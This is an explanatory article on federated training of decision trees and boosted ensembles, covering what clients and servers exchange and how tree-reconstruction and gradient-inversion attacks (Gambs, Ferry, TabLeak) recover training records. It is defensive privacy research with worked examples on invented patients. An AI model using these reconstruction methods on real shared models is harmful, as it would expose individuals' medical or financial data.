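# Security and privacy risks of sharing decision-tree models with a federated server

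## Decision trees and federated learning

Federated learning lets several organisations train one machine-learning model while each keeps its own records. Each participant, such as a hospital or bank, is called a client. It trains on its own data and sends the results to a server, which combines them and returns a joint model. Most research on federated learning concerns neural networks, but hospitals and banks keep much of their data about people in tables, for which decision trees are a common choice. A decision tree applies a series of simple tests to a record, such as whether a patient is younger than 60, to reach a prediction. The tests are derived directly from the training data, so a client that sends its trees to a server also reveals something about the people in its records, and how much it reveals depends on what the trees store.

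### How a tree learns from a table

Take eight invented patients of one hospital:

| Patient | Age | Systolic blood pressure | Stroke |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38 | 120 | no |
| B | 45 | 150 | no |
| C | 52 | 128 | no |
| D | 57 | 135 | no |
| E | 63 | 155 | yes |
| F | 66 | 125 | no |
| G | 71 | 160 | yes |
| H | 78 | 130 | yes |

The task is to predict stroke from age and blood pressure. Training starts with all eight patients in one node, the root, and searches for the split (a test on one feature) that best separates the patients who had a stroke from those who did not. *SoK* (Chatel, Pyrgelis and colleagues, 2021), a survey of joint tree training, lists several criteria for choosing the best split. A common one is the Gini impurity, which is one minus the sum of the squared class shares in the node. A node with only one class scores 0, and an even mix of two classes scores 0.5. At the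 root, three of the eight patients had a stroke, so the impurity is 1 − (3/8)² − (5/8)² ≈ 0.47.

The algorithm now tries every threshold on every feature. "Age below 60" puts four patients on the left, none of whom had a stroke (impurity 0), and four on the right, three of whom did (impurity 0.375). The average impurity, weighted by the number of patients, is 0.19. The best threshold on blood pressure, 152.5, gives 0.21, which is higher, so the root tests age. The number 60 is halfway between 57 and 63, the ages of D and E.

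The left node needs no further split. On the right, the same search finds the test "blood pressure below 127.5", which separates F from E, G and H and completes the tree. Each of the three leaves stores the class counts of the patients who reached it: four without a stroke in the first, one without in the second, and three with a stroke in the third. The second leaf therefore describes a single person, F. To make a prediction for a new patient, the tree applies the tests until it reaches a leaf, then returns that leaf's majority class or its class shares.

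This search is greedy. It takes the best split at each node and never checks whether a worse first split would lead to a better tree.

### Forests and boosted trees

A tree grown this far fits the eight patients it was trained on perfectly but will often do badly on new ones. Both standard remedies use many trees. In a random forest, each tree trains separately on a bootstrap sample, a random draw of records with replacement, so some patients appear more than once and others not at all. Each tree also uses only a random subset of the features. The forest then combines the trees' outputs by voting or averaging.

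Boosted trees come one after another, and each new tree corrects the errors of those before it. Chen and Guestrin (2016), in *XGBoost*, described the version on which many federated systems build. Every record carries a running score z. It starts at a common initial value, and each tree adds the value of the leaf that the record reaches, multiplied by a learning rate η between 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no question the sigmoid function turns the score into a probability, as *ZKBoost* (2026), a paper on verifiable XGBoost training, sets out:

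p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The usual measure of error here is the log loss, −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)], where y is 1 for a patient who had a stroke and 0 for one who did not. Differentiating it once and then twice with respect to z gives two numbers per record, the gradient g and the Hessian h:

g = p − y

h = p(1 − p)

The gradient gives the size and direction of the error. The Hessian measures how sharply the loss curves at that point. It peaks at 0.25 when p is one half and shrinks towards zero as the prediction nears certainty.

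Write G and H for the sums of g and h over all records in a node. Chen and Guestrin approximate the loss by a quadratic, so that giving a leaf the value w changes the total by Gw + ½(H + λ)w². The best leaf value is the one that minimises this expression:

w = −G / (H + λ)

At that value the expression equals −½G²/(H + λ). The gain of a split is the amount by which two separate leaves improve on one:

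Gain = ½ [ G_L²/(H_L + λ) + G_R²/(H_R + λ) − (G_L + G_R)²/(H_L + H_R + λ) ] − γ

The subscripts L and R mark the left and right child nodes. The user chooses λ, which pulls leaf values towards zero, and γ, a fixed penalty for each additional leaf. The algorithm therefore rejects any split that improves the fit by less than γ.

The eight patients show the formulas at work. Let every prediction start at p = 0.5, with λ = 1 and γ = 0. Each patient with a stroke then has g = −0.5, each of the others has g = 0.5, and everyone has h = 0.25. For "age below 60", the left side has G = 2 and H = 1, and the right side has G = −1 and H = 1. The gain is ½(4/2 + 1/2 − 1/3) ≈ 1.08, against 0.97 for the best split on blood pressure, so age comes first again. If the tree stops there, its leaf values are −1 on the left and 0.5 on the right. (Splitting F off from the others would gain another 0.49, and a γ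 of 0.5 would be just enough to prevent it.)

With a learning rate of 0.3, the predicted risk falls to 0.43 for the four younger patients and rises to 0.54 for the four older ones. The second tree uses new gradients. F's gradient has grown from 0.5 to 0.54 because the first tree raised the predicted risk for F, who never had a stroke. The gradients of E, G and H have shrunk to −0.46.

Trying every threshold is slow on a large table, so Chen and Guestrin also describe an approximate search. It divides each feature into bins at its percentiles, adds up g and h within each bin, and considers only the bin edges as thresholds. This produces a histogram of gradient sums for each feature. Because these are sums, two hospitals training jointly can add their histograms to get exactly the histogram of the pooled table, provided they use the same bins and have built the same trees so far.

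### Training without pooling the records

Data can be divided among clients in two main ways. In horizontal federated learning, the clients hold the same features for different people, as when five hospitals each record age, blood pressure and strokes for their own patients. In vertical federated learning, they hold different features for the same people, as when a bank and an insurer share customers. Vertical clients must first match their records for each person, and sometimes only one client knows the outcome that the model should predict. The horizontal setting is the main concern here.

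*A Federated Random Forest Solution for Secure Distributed Machine Learning* (Cotorobai, Silva and Oliveira, 2025) describes a typical round of federated learning. The server sends the current joint model to the clients. Each client trains it further on its own records and sends back the update, and the server combines the updates into the next joint model. This repeats for a set number of rounds or until the model stops improving.

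With neural networks the combining step is usually parameter averaging, best known from an algorithm called FedAvg. A network is a long list of numbers, its parameters, and the server takes the mean of the clients' lists, weighted by how many records each client has:

θ = Σ (n_k / n) θ_k

Here θ_k is the parameter list of client k, n_k is its number of records, and n is the total number of records over all clients. If a hospital with 300 records learns a value of 0.2 for a parameter and a hospital with 100 records learns 0.6, the weighted average is 0.3. Averaging works because the networks have the same layout and start each round from the same parameter values, so the thousandth parameter has the same role in both.

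Trees have no such common layout. One hospital's root may test age and another's blood pressure, and no test lies halfway between the two. Even if both test age, one at 50 and the other at 70, moving the test to 60 would send some patients to leaves whose values came from a different group. Clients therefore send either whole trees, which the server can place side by side in one ensemble, or the sums G and H, from which the server or the clients can build one common tree.

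### Why trees remain in use

Many organisations already use tree models, even though neural networks are easier to combine. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms, gradient boosting made up 32% of reported uses of AI. Transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, came second with 10%, closely followed by random forests and single decision trees. Cotorobai and colleagues attribute the appeal of random forests in healthcare to their transparency, their resistance to overfitting and how little tuning they need.

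Accuracy used to be the main argument for trees, but that argument has weakened. *TabArena* (2025), a continuously updated benchmark, still ranked boosted trees as strong contenders, but neural networks had caught up when given enough computing time. Trees also face newer competition from tabular foundation models, which are large networks that are trained in advance on many tables and can predict on a new one without further training. *TabFM* (2026) presents one that outperforms tuned automated pipelines across TabArena's 51 datasets.

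Larger comparisons are less one-sided. *OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared boosted trees, neural networks and the foundation model TabPFN, all at their standard settings, on 1,815 datasets. Each family came first on about a third of them. Boosted trees trained much faster than neural networks and did best where features had skewed distributions, as hospital bills and bank balances tend to have.

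In *Beyond IID* (2026), a benchmark of 142 datasets, foundation models were competitive or better on tables of up to 100,000 rows. Tuned trees and conventional neural networks still led on larger tables and on grouped data, where the model must predict for a source absent from training, such as a new hospital. Several of the researchers behind the benchmark build foundation models, so they had little reason to favour the older methods. The newsletter post *When trees still beat tabular foundation models* also favours boosted trees for smaller tables with many categorical features.

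Foundation models have a further drawback for clients who cannot pool their records. In the mode that *Beyond IID* tested, the model takes the training rows themselves as input whenever it predicts. A single hospital can easily supply its own rows, but ten hospitals would have to pool their records, which federated learning was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Who might attack, and what they might try

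The mildest attacker is an honest-but-curious participant, who follows the protocol but tries to learn private data from the messages it receives. An honest-but-curious server is in a strong position because it receives each client's trees or sums separately and knows who sent them. Some protections limit what such a server can learn, such as secure aggregation, which shows it only the total of all messages, and homomorphic encryption, which lets it add numbers it cannot read.

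An honest-but-curious client sees only what the server passes on, but that may include a joint ensemble containing the other clients' trees unchanged. Hiding messages from the server does not prevent this exposure. *TimberStrike* (Di Gennaro, De Lucia and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks by a single such client, which trains normally and studies the other clients' trees.

A malicious participant breaks the protocol, for example by sending fabricated trees or skipping a step. Chatel and colleagues point out that a client can always falsify its own training data. The protocols they surveyed therefore guard against wrong computations but not against false inputs. Participants of either kind may also collude and combine what they have seen.

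The last attacker is an outsider who takes no part in training. An outsider may obtain the finished model because a client publishes, sells or loses it, and can then read every split and leaf value. An outsider who can only submit records and see the predictions has less information, but still has some. Encrypting the messages sent during training does not protect against either kind of access. Differential privacy, which adds randomness so that no single record can change the result much, can limit what the finished model reveals.

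These attackers have three broad aims. In reconstruction, the attacker tries to recover training records from the tree alone. They might work out that the hospital treated someone of about 66 with a blood pressure of about 125 and no stroke. In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and tries to tell whether it was in the training data, which is harmful when the data come from, say, an HIV clinic. In tampering, the attacker targets the model rather than the records. For example, a client might send altered trees to make the joint model miss certain frauds.

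Tampering requires a malicious participant, but the other two risks require only someone who looks closely at what they legitimately receive. Researchers were slow to test how much such an observer could learn from tree models. When Chatel and colleagues reviewed 103 papers in 2021, they found that most protected the raw records and paid little attention to what the values exchanged during training might reveal. They warned that these values could leak information, but knew of no concrete attack that exploited the aggregate statistics. Four years later, Di Gennaro and colleagues still described privacy attacks on horizontally federated trees as unexplored.

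## What clients and the server send when they train trees together

What an observer can learn from joint training depends first on which messages they receive. Federated tree methods replace parameter averaging in several ways, and each reveals different information about a hospital's patients to the server and the other clients.

### Why two trees have no average

Suppose two hospitals each train a tree with a single split. The first tests whether age is below 60 and stores −1 in its left leaf and 0.5 in its right. The second tests whether blood pressure is below 140 and stores −0.8 and 0.6. Because the trees split on different features, the server could average only the leaf values, giving −0.9 and 0.55. But −1 was the best value for people under 60, and −0.8 was the best for people with low blood pressure. The average, −0.9, is not the best value for either group. It is also unclear which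 averaged leaf applies to a 50-year-old with a blood pressure of 150, who goes left in the first tree and right in the second.

In deeper trees, the problem also affects the lower nodes. A node receives only the records that the tests above it send there, so nodes in the same position of two trees can contain the same test but apply it to different people. Further training cannot repair a bad average either. Li, Wu and colleagues point out in *FedTree* that a tree's thresholds and leaf values come from statistics of the records, and that gradient descent cannot adjust them.

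Unlike nodes, predictions can be averaged. For the 50-year-old, the two trees predict −1 and 0.6, which average to −0.2. This calculation needs both trees intact, so in tree concatenation the server keeps every tree and combines only the outputs. In histogram aggregation, before any tree exists, the server adds up the statistics used to choose the splits.

### Sending whole trees

In the federated random forest of Cotorobai and colleagues, the server sends training code to each hospital, which trains a forest on its own patients' records and sends back the whole forest. The server then builds a joint forest by drawing trees at random from each hospital's forest, in proportion to a weight such as the hospital's share of the records. If three hospitals send 100 trees each and have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the joint forest contains 50, 30 and 20 of their trees, although the server has received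 all 300. In optional further rounds, the server sends the joint forest back and each hospital adds new trees.

Each tree learns from only one hospital's patients, which reduces accuracy when hospitals are small. On records from an AIDS drug trial, splitting the data among ten clients lowered accuracy from 0.88 to 0.81 and recall, the share of positive cases the model finds, from 0.61 to 0.24.

Flower, an open-source framework for federated learning, concatenates boosted trees. The code in Flower's *Quickstart XGBoost* shows a round of its Bagging mode:

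1. The server sends the clients the joint model, which is empty at first.
2. Each client runs the joint model on its own records, computes gradients from the errors and trains one new tree, or more if the user asks for them.
3. The client cuts the new trees out of the model and sends them to the server, together with the number of records it trained on.
4. The server appends the trees to the joint model in order of arrival and starts the next round.

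With three clients and 50 rounds, training produces an ensemble of 150 trees that every client can read. "Bagging" is short for bootstrap aggregation, and Flower's XGBoost tutorial says each client trains on a random subsample. However, the default sampling rate is 1, so every tree uses all of the client's training records. Flower's *Federated XGBoost with bagging aggregation* (2023) also started from an empty model and local trees. Flower has since moved its tutorial to a new message interface, but clients still send whole trees.

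In Flower's Cyclic mode, only one client trains per round. The code in Flower's *Source code for flwr.server.strategy.fedxgb_cyclic* (2025) selects the client by round number, sends it the current ensemble and replaces the joint model with the ensemble the client returns. If three hospitals each add one tree per turn, trees 1, 4 and 7 come from the same hospital.

Bagging has no such fixed order, but clients can still work out which trees came from the same client. XGBoost's standard model file stores H for every node as "sum_hessian", and the Flower tutorial's code sends the trees in that format unmodified. At the root, H is the sum of p(1 − p) over all of a client's records. If predictions start at 0.5, the root H starts at 75 for a hospital with 300 patients and at 25 for one with 100. Each client trains on the same records every round, so its root H changes little from one round to the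 next. Di Gennaro and colleagues grouped 90 trees from three clients by matching each tree to the nearest root H in the previous round. This method shows a client which trees describe the same set of patients, but not the names of the other hospitals. The server's operator can already see which client sent each tree.

Another weakness of a joint ensemble of local trees is that a tree that fits one hospital's patients may predict poorly for another's. *Gradient-less Federated Gradient Boosting Trees with Learnable Learning Rates* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) proposes a system called FedXGBllr to correct for this. Each client first trains a complete ensemble on its own and sends it to the server with a client ID. The server sorts the ensembles by ID and sends all of them, IDs included, to every client.

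The clients train no more trees after that. Each client runs its own records through the whole collection of trees, so each patient's record becomes a list of tree outputs. If five clients trained 100 trees each, the list has 500 outputs. Each client then trains a small convolutional network on these lists to learn how much weight to give each tree. The outputs are in the same order at every client, so the networks' parameters correspond and the server can average them with FedAvg. Ten rounds were enough in the experiments.

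The trees reveal the sum of the gradients (G) and the sum of the Hessians (H) at each leaf, although Ma and colleagues presented sharing trees as a gain in privacy because clients never share gradients or Hessians directly. A leaf value is −G/(H + λ) multiplied by the learning rate, and the standard XGBoost file lists H beside it, so anyone who knows the training settings can calculate G.

NVIDIA's NVFlare framework also has Bagging and Cyclic modes. According to NVIDIA's *nvflare.app_opt.xgboost package*, Bagging runs for one round by default, which produces a federated random forest, while Cyclic runs for 100. In *Secure Federated XGBoost with CUDA-accelerated Homomorphic Encryption via NVIDIA FLARE*, Xu, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) argued that these modes are less likely to reveal sensitive information because the trees are part of a final model that every client receives anyway. This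 argument is weak because a tree can expose patients even if every client was meant to receive it.

NVIDIA's current guide, *Federated Learning for XGBoost*, lists the Hessian sums in saved trees as a security risk, and NVFlare clients now delete them before sending a tree. The clients still send the splits and leaf values. Deleting the sums removes the numbers that Di Gennaro and colleagues used to group trees in Bagging, but in Cyclic mode the order of the trees is still informative.

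### Sending sums instead of trees

Histogram aggregation produces one joint tree at a time, and every client's records contribute to every split. Take the eight patients from the earlier example, and suppose that hospital 1 treated A, B, E and F while hospital 2 treated C, D, G and H. As before, g starts at −0.5 for a patient with a stroke and 0.5 for one without, and h at 0.25 for everyone. The hospitals agree on four age bins and add up g and h within each:

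| Age | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 50 | G = 1, H = 0.5 | G = 0, H = 0 | G = 1, H = 0.5 |
| 50–59 | G = 0, H = 0 | G = 1, H = 0.5 | G = 1, H = 0.5 |
| 60–69 | G = 0, H = 0.5 | G = 0, H = 0 | G = 0, H = 0.5 |
| 70 and over | G = 0, H = 0 | G = −1, H = 0.5 | G = −1, H = 0.5 |

The last column is enough to choose a split. With λ = 1 and γ = 0, the gain is 0.17 for a threshold of 50, 1.08 for 60 and 0.97 for 70. The best threshold is therefore 60, and its gain is the same as on the pooled table. Each hospital then divides its own patients at 60, and the procedure repeats for the two child nodes.

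A server that receives the two middle columns separately learns that Hospital 1 had no patients in their fifties or over 70. It also learns that Hospital 2 had two patients over 70, because each contributes 0.25 to H, and that both had strokes, because their G is −1. In the first tree, the server can calculate the number of records in any bin by dividing H by 0.25. Li and colleagues considered it hard to infer outcomes from such sums, reasoning that this number is unknown.

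In NVFlare's histogram mode, clients first exchange summaries of how each feature is distributed to set the bins. They then send their sums for each node. In Xu and colleagues' example, with 30 features and 256 bins, that means 7,680 values of G and as many of H. The server adds up the clients' histograms and returns the total to all of them, and each client finds the best split itself. Clients can encrypt their histograms to hide them from the server, but every client still sees the total. If there are only two clients, each can subtract its own histogram from the total to get the other's, so NVIDIA's *NVFlare XGBoost User Guide* required at least three clients in the encrypted mode.

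This mode depends on XGBoost's federated plugin, which the developers stopped including in the prebuilt Python packages with version 3.4.0 in August 2026 (XGBoost, *3.4.1 Patch Release*, 2026). For secure training, NVIDIA directs users to a special development build of version 2.2.0.

In FedTree, the system of Li and colleagues, the server itself picks the split with the largest gain and sends the clients only the finished node, not the total histogram. Di Gennaro and colleagues observe that the node's description still includes its total G and H, so clients receive some sums, though far fewer than in NVFlare.

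FedTree also has to handle clients whose bins differ. The server can merge all the proposed bin edges into one list and send it back, or it can interpolate. When it interpolates, if a client's bin from 50 to 60 has G = 1 and the joint list adds an edge at 55, the server assigns 0.5 to each half. The edges also reveal how a client's values are distributed, because clients place them so that the bins hold roughly equal numbers of records. Edges at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 imply that about as many values lie between 0.1 and 0.2 as between 0.2 and 0.5.

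*FederBoost* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) has no separate server. One of the clients coordinates the training, and the protocol always uses secure aggregation, so the coordinator sees only totals. The bin edges are also found from totals. To find the age below which a quarter of all patients fall, the coordinator proposes an age, each client counts its own patients below it, and secure aggregation adds up the counts. The coordinator tries a lower age if the sum is too high and a higher one if it is too low, until the sum is about a quarter of all patients. Without secure aggregation, a client that reported zero would reveal that none of its patients were below the proposed age. Once the bins are set, the coordinator receives the total G and H for every bin, chooses each split and sends it to the other clients.

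Adding up histograms usually gives a better model than concatenating trees. Li and colleagues compared the methods using two clients and 50 trees. FedTree, which adds up histograms, matched or almost matched XGBoost trained on pooled data on all five datasets, while concatenation did worse than FedTree on four. On one of those four, a regression task, concatenation had an error of 0.289, compared with 0.079 for FedTree and 0.085 for clients that trained alone.

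Tian and colleagues ruled out concatenated forests because they believed that each client would need at least 63.2% of all records. But that figure is the average share of a dataset's records that appear in a bootstrap sample. In the AIDS trial data, three clients that each held less than a third of the records lost only 0.002 in accuracy compared with pooled training.

Histogram aggregation requires constant communication because the clients must report at every node. Ma and colleagues estimate that an ensemble of 500 trees of depth 8 can require about 100,000 exchanges. FedTree reduces this number by having clients send the histograms for a whole layer of the tree together.

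### Matching similar patients

SimFL lies between the two approaches. Clients build trees on their own records, but weight those records by how many similar ones the other clients hold. To find them, Li, Wen and He (2020), in *Practical Federated Gradient Boosting Decision Trees*, used locality-sensitive hashing, which turns each record v into a whole number in such a way that similar records usually get the same one:

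hash(v) = ⌊(a · v + b) / r⌋

The function multiplies each feature by a random weight from the vector a, adds the results and a random shift b, divides the total by a width r and rounds down. With weights of 0.5 for age and 0.1 for blood pressure, b = 2 and r = 10, patient F (aged 66, with a blood pressure of 125) gets 4. A 64-year-old at another hospital with a blood pressure of 128 also gets 4, while patient A (aged 38, with a blood pressure of 120) gets 3.

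The clients hash every record with several such functions and share the results, labelled with record IDs, with each other. For each of its own records, a client finds the record at every other client that shares the most hash values with it. The clients then take turns building trees. When hospital 2 builds a tree, hospital 1 takes each patient of hospital 2, adds up the gradients and Hessians of its own patients who match that patient, and sends hospital 2 the sums. If two patients of hospital 1 match the same patient of hospital 2, hospital 2 trains on that patient using the combined gradients of all three people. Hospital 2 sends the finished tree to everyone.

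If only one patient matches, the sum is that patient's own gradient. The gradient is g = p − y, where p is the predicted probability of a stroke and y is 1 if the patient had one and 0 otherwise, so a negative value means the patient had a stroke.

Li and colleagues prove that when there are fewer hash functions than features, infinitely many records fit the same hash values, so nobody can calculate the original exactly. They acknowledge that these records may all be close to one another, in which case an attacker still learns roughly what the patient's record contains.

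### Who sees what

The table describes each system without its optional encryption or added noise. In FederBoost, secure aggregation is part of the basic protocol.

| System | What the server sees of each client | What other clients see | Can a tree or statistic be tied to one client? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated random forest | Its whole forest | The selected trees, when the server sends the joint forest back | By the server, yes. The published algorithm also adds trees one client at a time, so their order may allow other clients to group them. |
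| Flower Bagging | Its new trees with H for every node, and its number of records | All trees, with H for every node | By the server, yes. Other clients can group trees by their root H but cannot name the client. |
| Flower Cyclic | The ensemble with its new tree added | All trees in the ensemble they receive | By the server, yes. Other clients can group trees by their position in the cycle. |
| FedXGBllr | Its whole ensemble and client ID, then its network parameters | Every client's ensemble and ID, then the averaged network | Yes, by everyone |
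| NVFlare, tree modes | Its new trees, without H | All trees, without H | By the server, yes. Other clients can use the order in Cyclic mode, but no longer H. |
| NVFlare, histogram mode | G and H for every bin | Total G and H for every bin | By the server, yes. Other clients can tie the totals only to the whole group, unless there are just two clients. |
| FedTree | Bin edges, and G and H for every bin | Splits, leaf values, and the total G and H of each node | By the server, yes. Other clients can tie them only to the whole group, unless there are just two clients. |
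| FederBoost | No separate server; the coordinating client sees only totals | Bin edges, splits and leaf values | Only to the whole group, unless there are just two clients |
| SimFL | No central server | Hash values for every record, and all trees; the client building a tree also receives gradient sums | Yes, and hash values even to a single record |

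## Why a shared tree reveals more than averaged network weights

People like decision trees partly because they can read them. Di Gennaro and colleagues argue that this readability also exposes the training data, since anyone who receives a tree sees its exact thresholds and decision paths. Neural network weights are much harder to read, and a server can average them, which mixes the clients' contributions. Secure aggregation lets the server do this without seeing any single client's weights. Trees therefore seem riskier to share, although attackers can also recover records from network updates and there is little evidence comparing the two.

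### Reading records off a tree

Take the tree that the hospital trained on patients A to H. Someone who receives it sees two tests and three leaves with class counts, which is enough to describe every patient:

| Patients | Age | Systolic blood pressure | Stroke |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | below 60 | unknown | no |
| 1 | 60 or over | below 127.5 | no |
| 3 | 60 or over | 127.5 or over | yes |

All of this is certain, and it can already harm someone. If a neighbour knows that a 63-year-old with a blood pressure of 155 was among the patients, only the last row fits. Everyone in that row had a stroke, so the neighbour learns that this patient did too.

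Gambs, Gmati and Hurfin (2012), in *Reconstruction Attack through Classifier Analysis*, turned this kind of reading into a general method. The attacker starts at the root with a record in which every feature could have any value. At each test along a branch, the attacker crosses out the values that would have led the other way. At the leaf, the attacker makes one copy of the record for each training example in the class counts and labels it with that example's class. After following every branch, the attacker has as many records as the training data, but each entry is a set of possible values. Gambs and colleagues call the result a probabilistic dataset and treat the remaining values of an entry as equally likely.

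To measure how much a tree gives away, they compare the uncertainty that remains with the uncertainty at the start. An entry with m equally likely values has an entropy of log₂ m bits. In the form used by Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Dataset Reconstruction from Interpretable Models*, the measure is an average over all n records and d features:

Dist = (1 / nd) Σ_i Σ_k (log₂ m_ik / log₂ M_k)

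Here m_ik is the number of values still possible for feature k of record i after the attack, and M_k is the number possible before it. A result of 1 means the tree revealed nothing about the features, and 0 means it revealed every value.

For the eight patients, suppose that ages run from 30 to 89 and blood pressures from 100 to 179, in whole numbers. The test on age leaves 30 of the 60 possible ages for each patient, so log₂ 30 / log₂ 60 ≈ 0.83 of the uncertainty about age remains. For blood pressure, the fraction stays at 1 for the four younger patients. It falls to 0.76 for F, who has 28 of 80 possible values left, and to 0.90 for the other three, who have 52. The average of all 16 entries is 0.88. A tree reveals more about features with fewer possible values. In Ferry and colleagues' example, which has four records and three features with two to six possible values each, the average is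 0.74, and the tree determines one entry exactly.

An average near 1 can be falsely reassuring because it hides differences between patients. The calculation for the eight patients also leaves out their outcomes, all of which the tree reveals, and the information in the thresholds. The threshold 127.5 is halfway between the nearest blood pressures on either side of it in that node. F is the only patient there with a lower value, so F's blood pressure and the lowest one in the third leaf must add up to 255. An attacker who learns either value can calculate the other.

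Gambs and colleagues tested their method on 200 records from Adult, a census dataset often used to predict income. The more of these records the tree had learned from, the closer the reconstruction came to the real data. Combining the reconstructions from two trees released at different times helped very little, lowering the distance from the real data by only 0.01 or 0.02, because a tree shows how many people satisfy a condition but not how to match them to the people in another tree. Federated systems often share dozens or hundreds of trees, so the privacy risk depends heavily on whether an attacker can match people across them. Ferry, Fukasawa and colleagues (2024), in *Trained Random Forests Completely Reveal your Dataset*, solved much of this matching problem for random forests, using the class counts that the popular library scikit-learn stores in every node.

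In a neural network trained on the same eight patients, each weight is the result of many small corrections, to which all the patients may have contributed, and no weight stands for a particular patient or age range the way a leaf can.

### What averaging hides

Suppose three hospitals of equal size train the same network and arrive at 0.5, −0.1 and 0.8 for one of its weights. The server averages these to 0.4 and sends the result back. An outsider who sees only the 0.4 cannot recover the three values, because infinitely many combinations have the same mean. Hospital 1 knows its own value, so it can work out that the other two add up to 0.7, but not what each one is. If the hospitals had sent trees, the server would have concatenated them and passed on all three unchanged, and hospital 1 could have studied each of the other two.

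Averaging protects the hospitals from each other if there are more than two, but not from the server, which receives all three values before averaging them.

Histogram aggregation also combines the clients' contributions, but it hides less than weight averaging. Every hospital contributes to every averaged weight, whereas a patient contributes to only one bin per feature. In the earlier example with two hospitals, only hospital 2 had patients aged 70 and over, so the total for that bin was hospital 2's own figure. The joint tree matches one trained on the pooled table, so a leaf with one patient still describes only that patient, however many hospitals take part, although it no longer shows where the patient was treated. Di Gennaro and colleagues got their highest accuracy with the two systems that add up histograms and with FedXGBllr, which sends every client's trees to all the others.

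### Which messages a server can add up

Secure aggregation shows the server only the sum of the clients' messages, so it works only when the server needs nothing else. The sum is enough for averaging network weights, as long as each client multiplies its weights by its number of records before sending them. It is also enough for histograms, since the split depends only on the totals.

A server that concatenates whole trees cannot use secure aggregation, because it needs each hospital's tree separately and secure aggregation reveals only the sum of their messages. For example, if hospital 1 sends the test "age below 60" as (1, 60), where 1 stands for age, and hospital 2 sends "blood pressure below 140" as (2, 140), the sum is (3, 200). This is not a meaningful test, and the server cannot recover the two original tests from it.

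Clients could partly get around this by each writing their tree into their own section of a long message and filling the rest with zeros, so that the sum contains all the trees side by side. If the clients kept secret who used which section, the server would not know which tree came from which hospital. But it would still see every tree in full, and so would every client that received the ensemble.

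### How a server recovers records from network updates

Without secure aggregation, the server sees each client's network update separately, and then the update may give away as much as a tree would. In the simplest case the server needs only a division. A neuron in the first layer of a network multiplies the patient's features x by its weights w, adds a bias b and, in the common ReLU design, passes the result on only if it is positive. When a patient activates the neuron, the gradients of the loss L for that patient are:

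∂L/∂w = δx

∂L/∂b = δ

The factor δ measures how strongly the neuron's output affects the loss, and it is the same in both lines. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains that dividing the first gradient by the second gives x exactly, unless δ is zero. If the patient is F and δ is 0.2, the server receives gradients of 13.2 and 25 for the two weights and 0.2 for the bias. Dividing the weight gradients by 0.2 gives 66 and 125, F's age and blood pressure.

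When clients compute the gradient over a batch of records, as they usually do, the division gives only a weighted mix of the patients who activated the neuron. An attacking server then typically searches for the records by inventing a batch, computing its gradient and comparing it with the one the client sent. It adjusts the invented records to bring the two gradients closer, and repeats this many times.

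*TabLeak* (Vero, Balunović and colleagues, 2023) adapted this search to tables, assuming an honest-but-curious server. A search by small adjustments works for a number such as blood pressure but not for a category, because there is nothing between "smoker" and "non-smoker". TabLeak therefore assigns a probability to each category during the search and chooses the most probable one at the end. The result also depends heavily on the starting point, so TabLeak runs the search from several random starting points, matches the records across the runs and takes the median of each value. Values on which the runs agree are usually correct, so the attacker can judge which results to trust without knowing the real data.

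Vero and colleagues tested the TabLeak attack on four datasets of census, credit, law-school and health records. They used a small, untrained network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. With batches of 32 records, the attack recovered between 70.8% and 84.9% of the values, depending on the dataset. A number counted as correct if it was within about a third of a standard deviation of the true value.

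Random guesses get many values right too. As a baseline, Vero and colleagues drew each value at random according to how often it occurs in the dataset, which a real attacker would not normally know. These are the results for Adult when the server already knew the outcomes:

| Batch size | TabLeak | Random guesses | Share of the remaining gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 95.2% | 53.9% | 90% |
| 32 | 79.3% | 58.0% | 51% |
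| 128 | 71.4% | 61.2% | 26% |

The last column shows TabLeak's gain over random guessing as a share of the largest possible gain. At a batch size of 32, the attack recovered about half of what guessing would have missed. Its accuracy fell only slightly, from 79.3% to 76.9%, when it had to infer the outcomes first. At a batch size of 128, its overall lead over guessing was modest. But it was still more than 93% correct on the quarter of values where its runs agreed most, so the low average does not protect a patient whose diagnosis is among them.

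The attack's accuracy depended heavily on the type of network. At a batch size of 32, it rose to 89.6% with three layers of 400 neurons each. With logistic regression, which has no hidden layers, it was 44.5%, worse than guessing. Accuracy also fell during training, from 79.1% in the first epoch (one pass through the training data) to 64.5% in the fifteenth. This drop does little to protect the clients, because the server can attack at the start.

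In the same test, adding random noise to the gradients at a scale of 0.01 left TabLeak no better than guessing and lowered the network's own accuracy only from 84.6% to 84.4%. Vero and colleagues point out that this noise does not formally guarantee differential privacy, and that smaller batches need more noise.

### Does longer local training help?

In the tests so far, each client sent the gradient from a single batch, a method called FedSGD. In FedAvg, which is more common in practice, a client trains for several steps and sends only the final weights. The server doesn't receive the intermediate weights or a list of which records were in each batch.

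In *Data Leakage in Federated Averaging*, Dimitrov, Balunović and colleagues (2022) overcame much of this with an attack that simulates the client's whole local training on invented images and adjusts the images until the final weights match the client's. The attack also uses the fact that the client trains on the same images in every epoch. When each client trained for ten epochs on ten batches of five images of handwritten characters, the attack recovered more than 45% of a client's images on average, compared with less than 10% for an earlier method.

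Vero and colleagues used the same kind of simulation for tables. In their test on Adult, the client had 32 records, the server knew the outcomes, and random guesses were 57.7% correct:

| Local epochs | TabLeak, one batch per epoch | TabLeak, four batches per epoch | Older attack, one batch per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.7% | 79.7% | 65.2% |
| 5 | 75.8% | 76.2% | 56.1% |
| 10 | 72.8% | 73.7% | 53.1% |

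Longer local training made the attack less accurate, but even after 40 local steps (ten epochs of four batches) it was still much more accurate than guessing. Anyone who had tested only the older attack, which was adapted from one for images, would have concluded that five epochs were enough to keep the records safe.

However, the clients in these experiments were very small. One held 32 records and the others held 50 images each. A hospital may train on thousands of patients, and it is not clear how much a server could recover from a client that large.

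Secure aggregation makes the attack even harder. Dimitrov and colleagues recovered some data from sums over several clients but described attacking sums over many clients as an unsolved problem. Di Gennaro and colleagues mention Loki, a later attack on networks that works even against secure aggregation.

### A server that alters the network

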